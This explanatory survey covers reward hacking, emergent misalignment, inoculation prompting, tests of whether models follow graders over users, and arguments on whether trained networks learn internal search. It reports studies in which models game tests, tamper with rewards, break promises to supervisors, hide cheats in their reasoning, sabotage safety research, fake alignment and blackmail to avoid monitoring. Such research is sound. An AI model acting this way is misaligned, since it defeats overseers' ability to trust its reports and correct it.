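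This shows that no general rule prevents reward from becoming a trained network's target. It is weaker evidence about what usually happens, because this network sees its rewards and its training penalizes any fixed preference for one lever. Even in this setup, a short rule such as "switch after five failures" would produce the behavior without representing reward as a goal, so the network might not be a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger's sense.

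### Reward optimization and specification gaming

Since 2022, language models have learned to cheat on many tasks, and some people took this as proof that Turner was wrong. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behavior. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to do what the reward measures, for instance by writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. Nearly all observed cases are specification gaming, which his essay was not about.

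He cites Anthropic's 2024 study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as evidence. In it, researchers tried to lead a model by small steps from mild gaming to rewriting its own reward function. The model rewrote it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This counts against a strong general drive to tamper, though the model sometimes tampered without training on that particular act.

Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments against reward becoming a network's main goal. He had reasoned that this could happen only if thoughts about reward arose early in training, when the network would know nothing about reward. That may be true of a robot that learns everything by trial and error, but a language model has already read a great deal about rewards, graders and AI systems that seek reward, so reinforcement learning could strengthen those ideas from the first step. He now considers reward optimization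 more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

The concession removes the main reason to think that reward-directed computations would be missing when reinforcement learning starts. If they are present and help increase reward, the policy gradient will strengthen them like any others.

### Different motivations can earn the same reward

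*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines these positions. It treats a network's behavior as the result of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions in some situations. A pattern gains influence when the actions it favors lead training to strengthen it. A pattern is a motivation for X if it favors actions that it predicts will lead to X. This definition describes how a network behaves and doesn't require a separate goal inside it, so a motivation in this sense need not be a mesa-objective.

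To work out what training favors, they draw a diagram of causes and effects. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another network. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which patterns gain influence, and that influence lasts into ordinary use, where it has further effects. A motivation aimed at almost any point in this chain can do well in training:

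- **Seeking reward, or something close to it.** The network favors whatever it predicts will score well. Mallen and Shlegeris call the wider family fitness-seekers, because a network might instead aim directly at keeping its influence after training.
- **Seeking something that reward leads to.** A network with some long-term aim might score well because this gets it into use, where it can pursue that aim. They call such a network a schemer.
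- **A mixture of narrow habits.** One habit passes tests, another flatters the scoring network, and a third exploits a known bug. Together they earn as much as a single general aim would.

All of these could produce the same outputs throughout training and then behave differently in a new situation. If a grader disappeared, a habit of passing tests might continue, while a network with a long-term aim might exploit the grader's absence. *Fitness-Seekers* describes a possible way to tell them apart, called an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own reward in an isolated setting. A model whose only goal is its current reward should set it to the maximum. One whose goal is to be deployed has a reason to decline, because accepting would expose it as misaligned. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it may well not.

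The list above leaves out doing what the developers want because, if some tests are wrong, a network that writes correct programs will fail them and earn less than one that also games them. Mallen and Shlegeris think good intentions could still survive, since training stops well short of the best possible score and what a model learned in pretraining still has a large influence on its behavior. They also expect that many current models finish training without certain cheats that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

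The account is most useful for showing that a high reward doesn't by itself imply a particular motivation. It is less useful for predicting which motivation training will produce, because that depends on details such as the order in which habits form. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model won't help much if each habit strongly affects which ones can form later.

### Testing whether models follow the grader

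A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its users behave alike when the grader and users favor the same behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish them by changing what models believe the grader and users favor. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader favored one style of code and users favored another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both sets described only the preferences, not how an AI system responds to them. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the style of their code.

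They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most tests. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models chose what the grader supposedly preferred more often as the run went on. The results changed much less over the run when the documents instead described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made the models respond more to the grader's supposed preferences specifically, and not just to those of any authority.

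In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish the task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the opposite.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
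|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The main change was therefore the drop to 9% after it learned that honesty would score well and that its developers wanted the task finished.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They measured how much the models' use of a coding style changed when the grader's supposed preference reversed. Training to cheat raised the average change from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

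These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on what it believes a grader rewards. They don't establish reward optimization in Turner's sense, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values a grader's approval for itself or as a means to something else, and none of these tests offered reward in place of the task. The o3 results come from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. But they count against the idea that practice at cheating teaches only particular tricks, since the documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned.

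Some evidence also comes from inside networks. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents easily gamed environments differently from others, and that the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, so the representation had been contributing to that reward.

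### When cheating leads to wider misbehavior

The same reward can also teach a model things that have little to do with the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues told models about three ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through extra training documents or through hints in the prompt. The models could end the program with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or add a file that changes the test report to "passed". The models then went through reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training, where these cheats worked.

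The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. They cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research, and pretended to share their trainers' aims, although training had not rewarded any of these behaviors. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave more broadly.

Three outside groups have since looked for the same effect. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt described two ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They then measured misbehavior in ten ways, including whether a model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague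 to expand its own role. The average score rose as cheating became more common, ending between 0.25 and 0.36 in the five runs. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found a less consistent effect. Their models, from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families, usually learned to cheat, but most measures of misbehavior stayed low. In one test, however, a 7-billion-weight Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another, although the two runs differed only in their random starting point.

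Without the KL penalty, models often wrote openly about the cheat in their reasoning. With the penalty at β = 0.02, some cheated but wrote as though they were solving the problem. One possible explanation is that the penalty applies to every token, so long, honest-looking reasoning that stays close to the starting model incurs little penalty, and only the few tokens that carry out the cheat have to change.

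Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found no wider misbehavior. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, without hints, in many coding environments that called for different cheats. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. In one environment, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about the same as before training on evaluations of character and sabotage.

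| Study | Models | What the models knew about cheats beforehand | Wider misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude | Hints or documents | Strong and consistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Hints | Clear |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints, documents or both | Uneven |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Nothing added | None found |

The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because Yudelson and Ivanov made both of theirs broadly misaligned by fine-tuning them on examples of bad behavior. They suspect that a model which practices a few cheats, after reading that these are "reward hacking", may learn something general about its own character, while a model that discovers many separate tricks learns a set of techniques. Their models behaved more like the second case. In unfamiliar environments they often tried one exploit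 and stopped, even when a better one was readily available, which isn't what a strong general drive for reward would produce. But the studies differ in too many ways to show whether this explanation is right.

### Changing the instructions changes what the reward teaches

In Anthropic's study, the researchers also prevented most of the wider misbehavior by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although it still cheated and earned the reward. This method is called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with a prompt stating that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their inoculated models cheated, but scored about the same on misbehavior as models that had never learned to cheat.

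The policy gradient suggests how this could work. The model's output y depends on its prompt x, so each training step follows R ∇ln π(y | x). The same cheat can earn the same reward after two different prompts, even though different computations may have produced it. Training can strengthen the habit of following instructions if the prompt permits cheating, but if the prompt forbids it, the cheat has to come from something else, perhaps a readiness to disobey, which could also affect the model's behavior in other situations.

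How much the model has left to learn may matter too. If a prompt made the model cheat every time from the start, every output would earn the same reward and the gradient would vanish. Consistent with this, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* that the more strongly a prompt brings out the bad behavior before training, the better it works as an inoculation.

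The explanation based on disobedience doesn't easily account for another experiment by Yudelson and Ivanov. They told their models in the strongest terms never to cheat, while continuing to reward cheating. Cheating dipped briefly and then returned, but no wider misbehavior followed. When the models cheated, their reasoning didn't mention the instruction. Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation, and their prompt encouraging cheating produced the highest average misbehavior. In a later exchange, they agreed that the rates were too low and too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

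Inoculation also doesn't erase what a model has learned. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models cheated almost every time with a training prompt that hinted at the loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed the hint. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the bad behavior back in models fine-tuned on insecure code. The training had tied the behavior to certain prompts, so its absence under ordinary prompts is weak evidence that the model can no longer produce it.

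Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the same permission in advance, without using a prompt. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. Afterward, the model spoke well of cheating and defended that view in debate, but these stated views were a poor guide to what a reward for cheating would teach it. When it then learned to cheat, its misbehavior scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. When the documents instead linked cheating to an unrelated style of moral reasoning, the model adopted that style once it had learned to cheat, as intended. The researchers suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

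## Why training might favor a network that searches

Training strengthens whatever computations lead to a low loss or a high reward. A search could be one of them, but it has to do better than stored answers and rules of thumb, which need less computation each time the network runs. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued that search becomes worth the extra computation when tasks vary enough. They also described several features of training that would make search less likely.

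### Tuning in advance or searching at run time

A short set of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network trained on it would gain nothing by learning to search. Chess has far too many positions for a short set of rules to be enough. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best chess, Go and shogi programs of the time used a tree search, which works through possible moves and replies. Programmers had written the search by hand, and a trained network only guided it. Without that hand-written search, a network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

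They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking out the best of 1,024 options takes 10 bits. Reaching a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits, and these can come from two places. The training algorithm can tune the network's habits in advance, but those habits have to work in every situation the network may meet. A network that searches only has to find a good action for the situation it is in. Their model of this trade-off is

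x\* = argmax [(P − f(x))/N + x]

- N is the number of different situations in the environment, each of which needs its own policy, or way of acting.
- P is the total optimization that training supplies, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits the network supplies in each situation by searching at run time.
- f(x) is the part of P that training uses up in building a network capable of x bits of search. It can't be more than P.
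- x\* is the value of x that gives the most optimization per situation.

Training must divide the remaining P − f(x) bits of tuning among N situations, but x applies in full to each one because the network runs its search afresh each time.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. If, for example, f(x) = x² and P = 100, each further bit of search takes more bits to build than the last. The expression is then largest at x = N/2, except that x cannot exceed 10, because building 10 bits of search uses all 100 bits.

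| N | x\* | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Search improves the total by only 1% with two situations but doubles it with 20. In general, with N situations, another bit of search is worth having as long as it takes fewer than N bits of training.

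### How the answer depends on the assumptions

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and small changes to it can reverse the result. In the model, every situation needs a completely different policy. If 20 situations fall into two groups that each share a policy, N is effectively 2, and x\* drops from 10 to 1.

The model also assumes that building a search takes the same amount of optimization however varied the environment is, because search is a general method. If the network instead needed separate machinery for proposing and judging options in each situation, so that f(x) = Nx², the two Ns would cancel and x\* would be 0.5 for any number of situations.

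With f(x) = x², training can also build a little search with almost no bits. If any search first requires 50 bits of basic machinery, the best amount of search is zero for any N up to 14. At N = 15 it jumps to about 7 bits, the most that training can build with the bits that remain. A limit on run-time computation also matters. If it allows only 3 bits of search, x\* is 3 for both N = 10 and N = 20.

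Finally, the model adds the two kinds of bits together as if they were equally easy to get. In a search by trial and error, each further bit requires checking twice as many candidates. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves a related theorem for systems that search for a solution and can recognize it when they find it. Each bit by which learning shortens the compressed solution halves the search time. If training raises the probability of the right answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the system finds it about 1,000 times sooner. Well-tuned habits therefore make search faster as well as less necessary, so a network might well use both habits and search.

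Almost every long context in a language model's training text is new, which suggests an enormous N. But the contexts don't need completely different policies, since the same grammar, spelling and facts apply to millions of them. The theoretical model fits a small share of tokens much better, such as the next move in a chess game record or the answer printed below a puzzle. These tokens are so rare that a search that helped only with them would lower the average loss very little.

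### Compression, simplicity and capacity

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a search can be a compressed form of a complicated policy. Suppose a maze has 300 two-way forks. Storing the route takes 300 bits, and storing the routes through 1,000 such mazes takes 300,000. A program that tries paths and backs out of dead ends has the same length however many mazes there are. If a maze is long enough, the program is shorter than the route through that maze alone, so a training process that favored short programs could produce a general maze solver from a single example. Random labels have no structure to exploit, so compression would not help a network that had to learn them.

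Training favors simplicity to some extent. Developers sometimes encourage it deliberately by penalizing large weights or making a network use the same weights in many places. The architecture also favors simple functions, so networks tend to fit them even without a penalty. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) compares this tendency with Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that assigns higher probability to shorter programs.

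Increasing a network's size, or capacity, could make it more or less likely to learn to search. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches, but it can also store more answers, so it is under less pressure to compress than a network that is small for its task. Even the largest language models have to compress a great deal, because their weights can't hold tens of trillions of tokens word for word.

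A 2022 forum essay, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, disputes the argument that a preference for simple programs favors search. Short programs can be extremely slow. One of the shortest ways to sort a list, for example, is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order. Gradient descent has a fixed amount of computation and memory to work with, and whatever a search uses is unavailable for running a better set of rules. According to the essay, training will probably produce something closer to a thermostat, which compares a reading with a target and acts, than to a program that works through many options. The main exception would be tasks with few shortcuts, such as finding a way through randomly generated mazes.

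In the comments, one reader argued that simple behaviors take up more of the space of possible weights, so gradient descent is more likely to find them. The author replied that gradient descent favors functions with a small norm, a measure of size, and that these need not have short descriptions. Part of the disagreement was about the word "search". The author meant evaluating many candidates before returning the best one, while the researcher John Wentworth meant any general method for solving problems. People working on a hard problem may break it into parts and look for analogies, comparing only a few complete solutions. Wentworth would call this search, but the author hardly would.

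The essay makes a convincing case that a preference for simple networks doesn't by itself imply search. Its case is weaker against the argument from variety, which depends on how well a search performs, not on how short it is. Still, its example of AlphaStar is a reason for caution about that argument. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a complicated and varied strategy game, extremely well, and very likely does so without comparing many possibilities before each action.

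### Predicting people who plan

People wrote most of the training text, and they often planned what they did and said. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behavior might require a process similar to human judgment, including motives for choosing one thing over another. A network that can predict what someone would do to get what they want already has much of what it would need to choose its own outputs to pursue a goal.

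This consideration applies to next-token training more directly than to most other tasks. In a chess game between strong players, the next move depends on what the players foresaw, so a network that looks ahead can predict it better. The same goes for a negotiation, or a story in which a character schemes for an inheritance. Much of the time, though, writers follow familiar patterns or announce what they are about to do, and the network can rely on that instead of looking ahead. The aims it has to infer also belong to the people in the text and change from one document to the next, so modeling them need not give the network a lasting aim of its own.

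### One forward pass allows little sequential work

A standard transformer runs every token through the same number of layers, however hard the prediction is. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much sequential work this allows. The measure is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can run without passing through something a person could read. The chain is at most 4,490 operations long in Google's smallest Gemma 3 model and at most 11,662 in the largest.

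That may seem like plenty, but most of those operations go into adding up long lists of numbers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network keeps for each position, and S is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, the depth is 4,920. Doubling d raises the depth only to 5,160, while doubling L doubles it. Developers have made models much larger without adding many layers, and Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown slowly.

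A network's depth limits how many steps it can do in sequence during a single pass. It could score all 30 or so legal moves in a chess position side by side, but considering the replies takes another stage, as does considering the replies to those, and each stage has to fit in the remaining layers. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, shallow circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary computers solve in reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that planning in a standard mathematical model of decisions is one of these problems, and they expect a network of limited depth to struggle with extensive planning in a single pass.

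### Penalties on running time

A fixed number of layers limits computation differently from a penalty on running time. The speed prior, a formal preference for programs that are both short and fast, adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits. Running 1,024 times as long therefore adds the same penalty as ten extra bits of length. This penalty is small enough that the prior could easily favor the maze program over the list of turns. A forward pass has no penalty for extra steps until the layers run out, after which no more steps are possible.

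Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes two ways training could select against extra reasoning because of the time it takes. The reasoning might use resources that would otherwise have improved the score, or training might favor faster algorithms regardless of the score. There is little reason to expect the second effect in a standard transformer, because it runs all its layers every time and saves no time by leaving one idle.

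Developers could deliberately add a penalty on running time, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might discourage mesa-optimizers. The penalty would push the training algorithm to work out useful rules in advance instead of leaving that to the network. The most extreme form of this idea is a conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a set of simple logic gates connected without loops.

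The conjecture grew out of *Open question*, a 2018 post by the researcher Paul Christiano. He was concerned about a predictor that has its own aims and predicts well only because it has worked out that doing so serves those aims. Christiano suspected that such a predictor could never be the smallest circuit that predicts well, since another circuit could do the same without the reasoning about aims.

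Most people who have replied since then have disagreed with him. One commenter proposed the task of taking any computer program as input and listing the first steps of its run. The smallest circuit for this task has to simulate whatever program it receives, including one that pursues a goal. Excluding tasks that already have goal-directed behavior built into them would rule out this example, but it would also rule out predicting human text.

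*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a more general counterexample. Suppose that for some set of tasks, the fastest solution is to learn, which means searching for a good policy and then running it. Sorting images according to examples in the input might be such a task. Suppose also that for at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy, one that does well in training and then fails harmfully. If we combine these tasks into one large task that begins by picking one of them at random, the smallest circuit that performs well on the large task is the same circuit as before, so it still searches for policies and still finds the deceptive one.

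A commenter objected that the fastest circuit might not learn at all, because it could store the finished policies. Hubinger answered that storage grows with the number of tasks but a learning algorithm does not, so the fastest circuit should be one that learns once there are enough tasks. A later commenter on Christiano's post called the argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer". Hubinger assumed that suitable tasks exist, and the terms are still too loosely defined for a strict proof either way. But the argument undermines the hope that a penalty on computation would be enough, because a fast search can find a policy that nobody selected for speed.

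### Reaching a search algorithm by small steps

Even if a search would lower the loss, gradient descent has to reach it through small changes that each help, or at least do little harm. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. A search has to propose candidates, predict their results, score them and select one. If the network proposes candidates but nothing later uses them, the proposals don't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't improve them. A large part of the algorithm may have to be in place before the loss falls, as in the toy model when search has a fixed overhead.

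However, some parts of a search are useful alone. Judging who is winning a chess game helps to predict the next move, and so does picking out a few likely moves. Training could build each part because it improves prediction, then connect them later. The small transformers that Rofin and colleagues trained also learned a two-stage mechanism in which only the second stage affected a prediction, so training can sometimes produce a part that does nothing alone. But a long search would need far more than two stages, with near-copies of the same machinery at several depths.

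### Writing supplies memory and time

Most of these obstacles shrink when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, which is called a chain of thought. Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers that differ by 4 and multiply to 221. It can write that 11 doesn't divide 221, then that 13 does and gives 17, and then that 17 − 13 = 4. The network can do each check in a few passes. The text records what the model has already ruled out, and the same weights carry out every check, so the network doesn't need a separate copy of the machinery for each one.

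*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning in TC⁰, the class of problems that certain fixed-depth circuits can solve. With unlimited written reasoning, transformers can simulate any computer program by recording its state and memory contents in the tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that writing T intermediate tokens raises the number of sequential steps available from the network's fixed depth to T.

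*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that writing out intermediate steps adds little to what a transformer can compute if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and that many sequential problems may need a number of steps proportional to the length. According to the paper, these results concern what a transformer could compute and don't guarantee that training will teach it to do so.

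Training does seem able to produce a network that searches, because writing out the steps makes search easier to learn as well as easier to run. People have published many worked solutions, some with false starts, and next-token training teaches a model to continue them one step at a time. Reinforcement learning can then make the written steps more frequent, as it did for Tsilivis and colleagues' models.

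In terms of the 2019 model, written reasoning raises the ceiling on x and lowers f(x). Hubinger and colleagues expected the networks of their time to be mostly collections of tuned habits, partly because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Developers now let models reason at length, which Sheffield and colleagues describe as the main way developers have increased sequential computation. The argument from variety is therefore considerably stronger for the reasoning models of 2026 than for the networks it was written about.

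The case is stronger mainly for search that takes place in writing. A model that can try options by writing them out has less need to search within a single forward pass, which weakens the case for a hidden search. If the network and its text count as one system, a model that proposes several solutions and keeps the best comes close to meeting Hubinger's definition of an optimizer. But the criterion for choosing the best often comes from the user's request, and may be different in the next conversation.

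Developers can also move work from written steps back into the network's forward pass. A reward that penalizes long answers also penalizes running time, so it favors models that do more in each pass. Some researchers train models to do the work of several written steps in a single pass.

### Designs that add hidden steps

Some recent designs do more computation between one readable token and the next. A looped transformer sends its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reported that OpenAI used this method in part of its GPT-6 Astra model, and that the company said it had limited how much it used the method so that the model's reasoning stays legible. Because a loop reuses its weights, the network doesn't need near-copies of the same weights at different depths.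 The effect on total depth may still be modest. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Text diffusion models, which repeatedly revise a whole block of text instead of writing one token at a time, could add far more. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that Google's DiffusionGemma has up to 28.6 times the hidden depth of the comparable Gemma 4 model. The figure falls to 1.1 times if people can understand the drafts the model passes between revisions.

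Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares it with GPT-5.5 on tasks that must be answered immediately. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it gets right half the time. It was 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and is probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. Astra's estimate is rough because it did so well on many of the tests.

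| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number-grid puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by another 12 points. The extra tokens let the network do more computation in parallel but add no layers, so a single pass is limited partly by how much it can compute in parallel. The weak results on sudoku and KenKen, which people often solve by trying a number and backtracking, suggest that long sequential searches still don't fit in one pass. The chess result could come from a short search or from very good pattern recognition, and researchers would have to examine the network's internals to find out which.

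## Learned gradient descent inside transformers trained to predict

Small transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence can learn to run an optimization algorithm, gradient descent, themselves. The network applies it to a small temporary model of the sequence it is reading, while its own weights stay fixed. The known examples use artificial data, and the algorithm is simple enough to work through by hand.

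Researchers found learned gradient descent in transformers while trying to explain in-context learning, which means getting better at a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations, a language model can usually translate the next word on the list, though nobody trained it on that exercise. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) proposes that a transformer can treat its input as a small training set and fit a model to it. The paper borrows the word "mesa-optimizer" from Hubinger and colleagues to stress that this algorithm came from training and not from the network's designers.

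### One attention layer as one gradient step

In an attention layer, each position computes three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The current position compares its query with the key of every position it can see by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. The result is the weight it gives to that position's value. A standard transformer then applies softmax to these weights. Linear attention, a simpler version, leaves softmax out:

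output = Σ value × (key · query)

Take the sequence 2, 1, 0.5, in which each number is half the one before. It contains two training pairs, 2→1 and 1→0.5. A model that predicts each number by multiplying the previous one by Φ has the squared-error loss

L(Φ) = ½(1 − 2Φ)² + ½(0.5 − Φ)²

The gradient of this loss is −2(1 − 2Φ) − (0.5 − Φ), which equals −2.5 at Φ = 0. With a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent moves Φ to 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Multiplying the latest number by 0.5 gives the correct prediction, 0.25.

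Linear attention can produce the same prediction. Suppose each position holds its own number and the one before it. The key is the previous number, the value is the position's own number, and the query is the latest number in the sequence, 0.5.

| Pair | Key | Value | Key × query | Value × (key × query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2→1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1→0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last column adds up to 1.25. Multiplying by a step size of 0.2, which the layer can store in its weights, gives 0.25 again.

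The two calculations agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent multiplies the two numbers in each pair, adds the products to get Φ, and then multiplies Φ by the latest number. Attention multiplies by the latest number before adding, so the layer gives the updated model's prediction without computing Φ separately.

Von Oswald and colleagues' Proposition 1 states this for sequences of vectors, where each item sₜ is a list of numbers and Φ is a matrix. The inner loss covers every pair of neighbors seen so far:

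Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖², for i from 1 to t − 1

Each token must hold the current item sₜ, the previous item sₜ₋₁, and an initial prediction Φ₀sₜ. The proposition gives weights with which one linear attention layer replaces the initial prediction with

(Φ₀ − η∇Lₜ(Φ₀)) sₜ

where η is the step size. This is exactly what the inner model would predict after one gradient step from Φ₀. The value at each position is now the initial model's error there, multiplied by η. With Φ₀ = 0, as in the example, the error is the number itself.

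A single step of fixed size doesn't suit every sequence. The step size of 0.2 suits the sequence 2, 1, 0.5 because it equals 1 divided by 2² + 1², the sum of the squared inputs. Given 4, 2, 1, the same layer would move Φ to 2 and predict 2, when the right answer is 0.5.

Proposition 2 shows how a network with several layers can avoid this. The earlier layers rescale the latest item, which for single numbers means dividing it by the sum of the squared inputs. For 4, 2, 1 that sum is 20, so the latest number becomes 0.05. Multiplying by 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 then gives the correct 0.5. With vectors, the network would have to multiply by the inverse of a matrix, which linear attention layers can only approximate, each improving on the last. After enough layers, one gradient step comes close to the best possible fit. (The full version adds a small penalty on large values of Φ.)

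### What the trained networks had learned

The propositions show that a transformer could work this way if someone chose its weights by hand. To see whether training would find such weights, von Oswald and colleagues generated sequences from simulated systems that change over time. In the simplest kind, each item was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus some noise. They drew a new random matrix for every sequence, so a network could predict well only by inferring the matrix from earlier items. In harder versions, the network saw only part of the system's state, or the state changed nonlinearly. The only training objective was the squared error in predicting the next item.

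The first experiments used a single layer of linear attention, with tokens that already held neighboring items. During training, the layer's loss fell to that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting point. The trained weights also had the pattern in Proposition 1, and the formula reproduced the layer's outputs almost perfectly. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it concerns the weights as well as how well the network predicts.

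Six-layer networks were harder to interpret. Each attention layer has several heads, separate attention computations that run in parallel. The weights in every head formed blocks, each close to a single number times the identity matrix. Replacing each block with its average reduced a head from 3,200 numbers to 16 and barely changed the loss. But the resulting formula was convoluted, and the researchers could not match it exactly to Proposition 2.

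They therefore fitted probes, which are simple linear readouts of a network's internal numbers. Probes predicted the next item more accurately from deeper layers and with longer contexts, as they would in almost any network that builds up a prediction gradually. A more specific finding was that probes could also recover the rescaled inputs that Proposition 2 requires, again more accurately from deeper layers. The networks seemed to be improving the prediction and the rescaling together.

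The researchers then gave standard transformers, with softmax, one item per token. These networks had to form the training pairs themselves, which they did in the first layer. After training, a probe of that layer's output at position 50 could recover item 49 almost perfectly but did much worse on older items. When each observation showed only part of the system's state, the layer kept about four earlier observations, which makes sense because several partial observations together can determine the whole state.

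In a seven-layer transformer, prediction error fell with context length almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict as well as possible rather than to imitate the network. The match is impressive, but different algorithms can have similar error curves when they all predict well.

In these results, gradient descent apparently did assemble near-copies of the same machinery at several depths, despite the doubt that it would. But each copy performs one simple operation that attention is well suited to, and even one copy lowers the loss, so training can add them gradually. A search through possible plans would be much harder to build this way.

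### Reusing the algorithm on a new task

Von Oswald and colleagues also gave a new task to a transformer trained only to predict how systems change over time. They listed inputs and answers from a random linear rule (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on) and asked for the answer to a new input. The transformer's error fell as the list grew, and it could also learn a second rule after the first within the same list.

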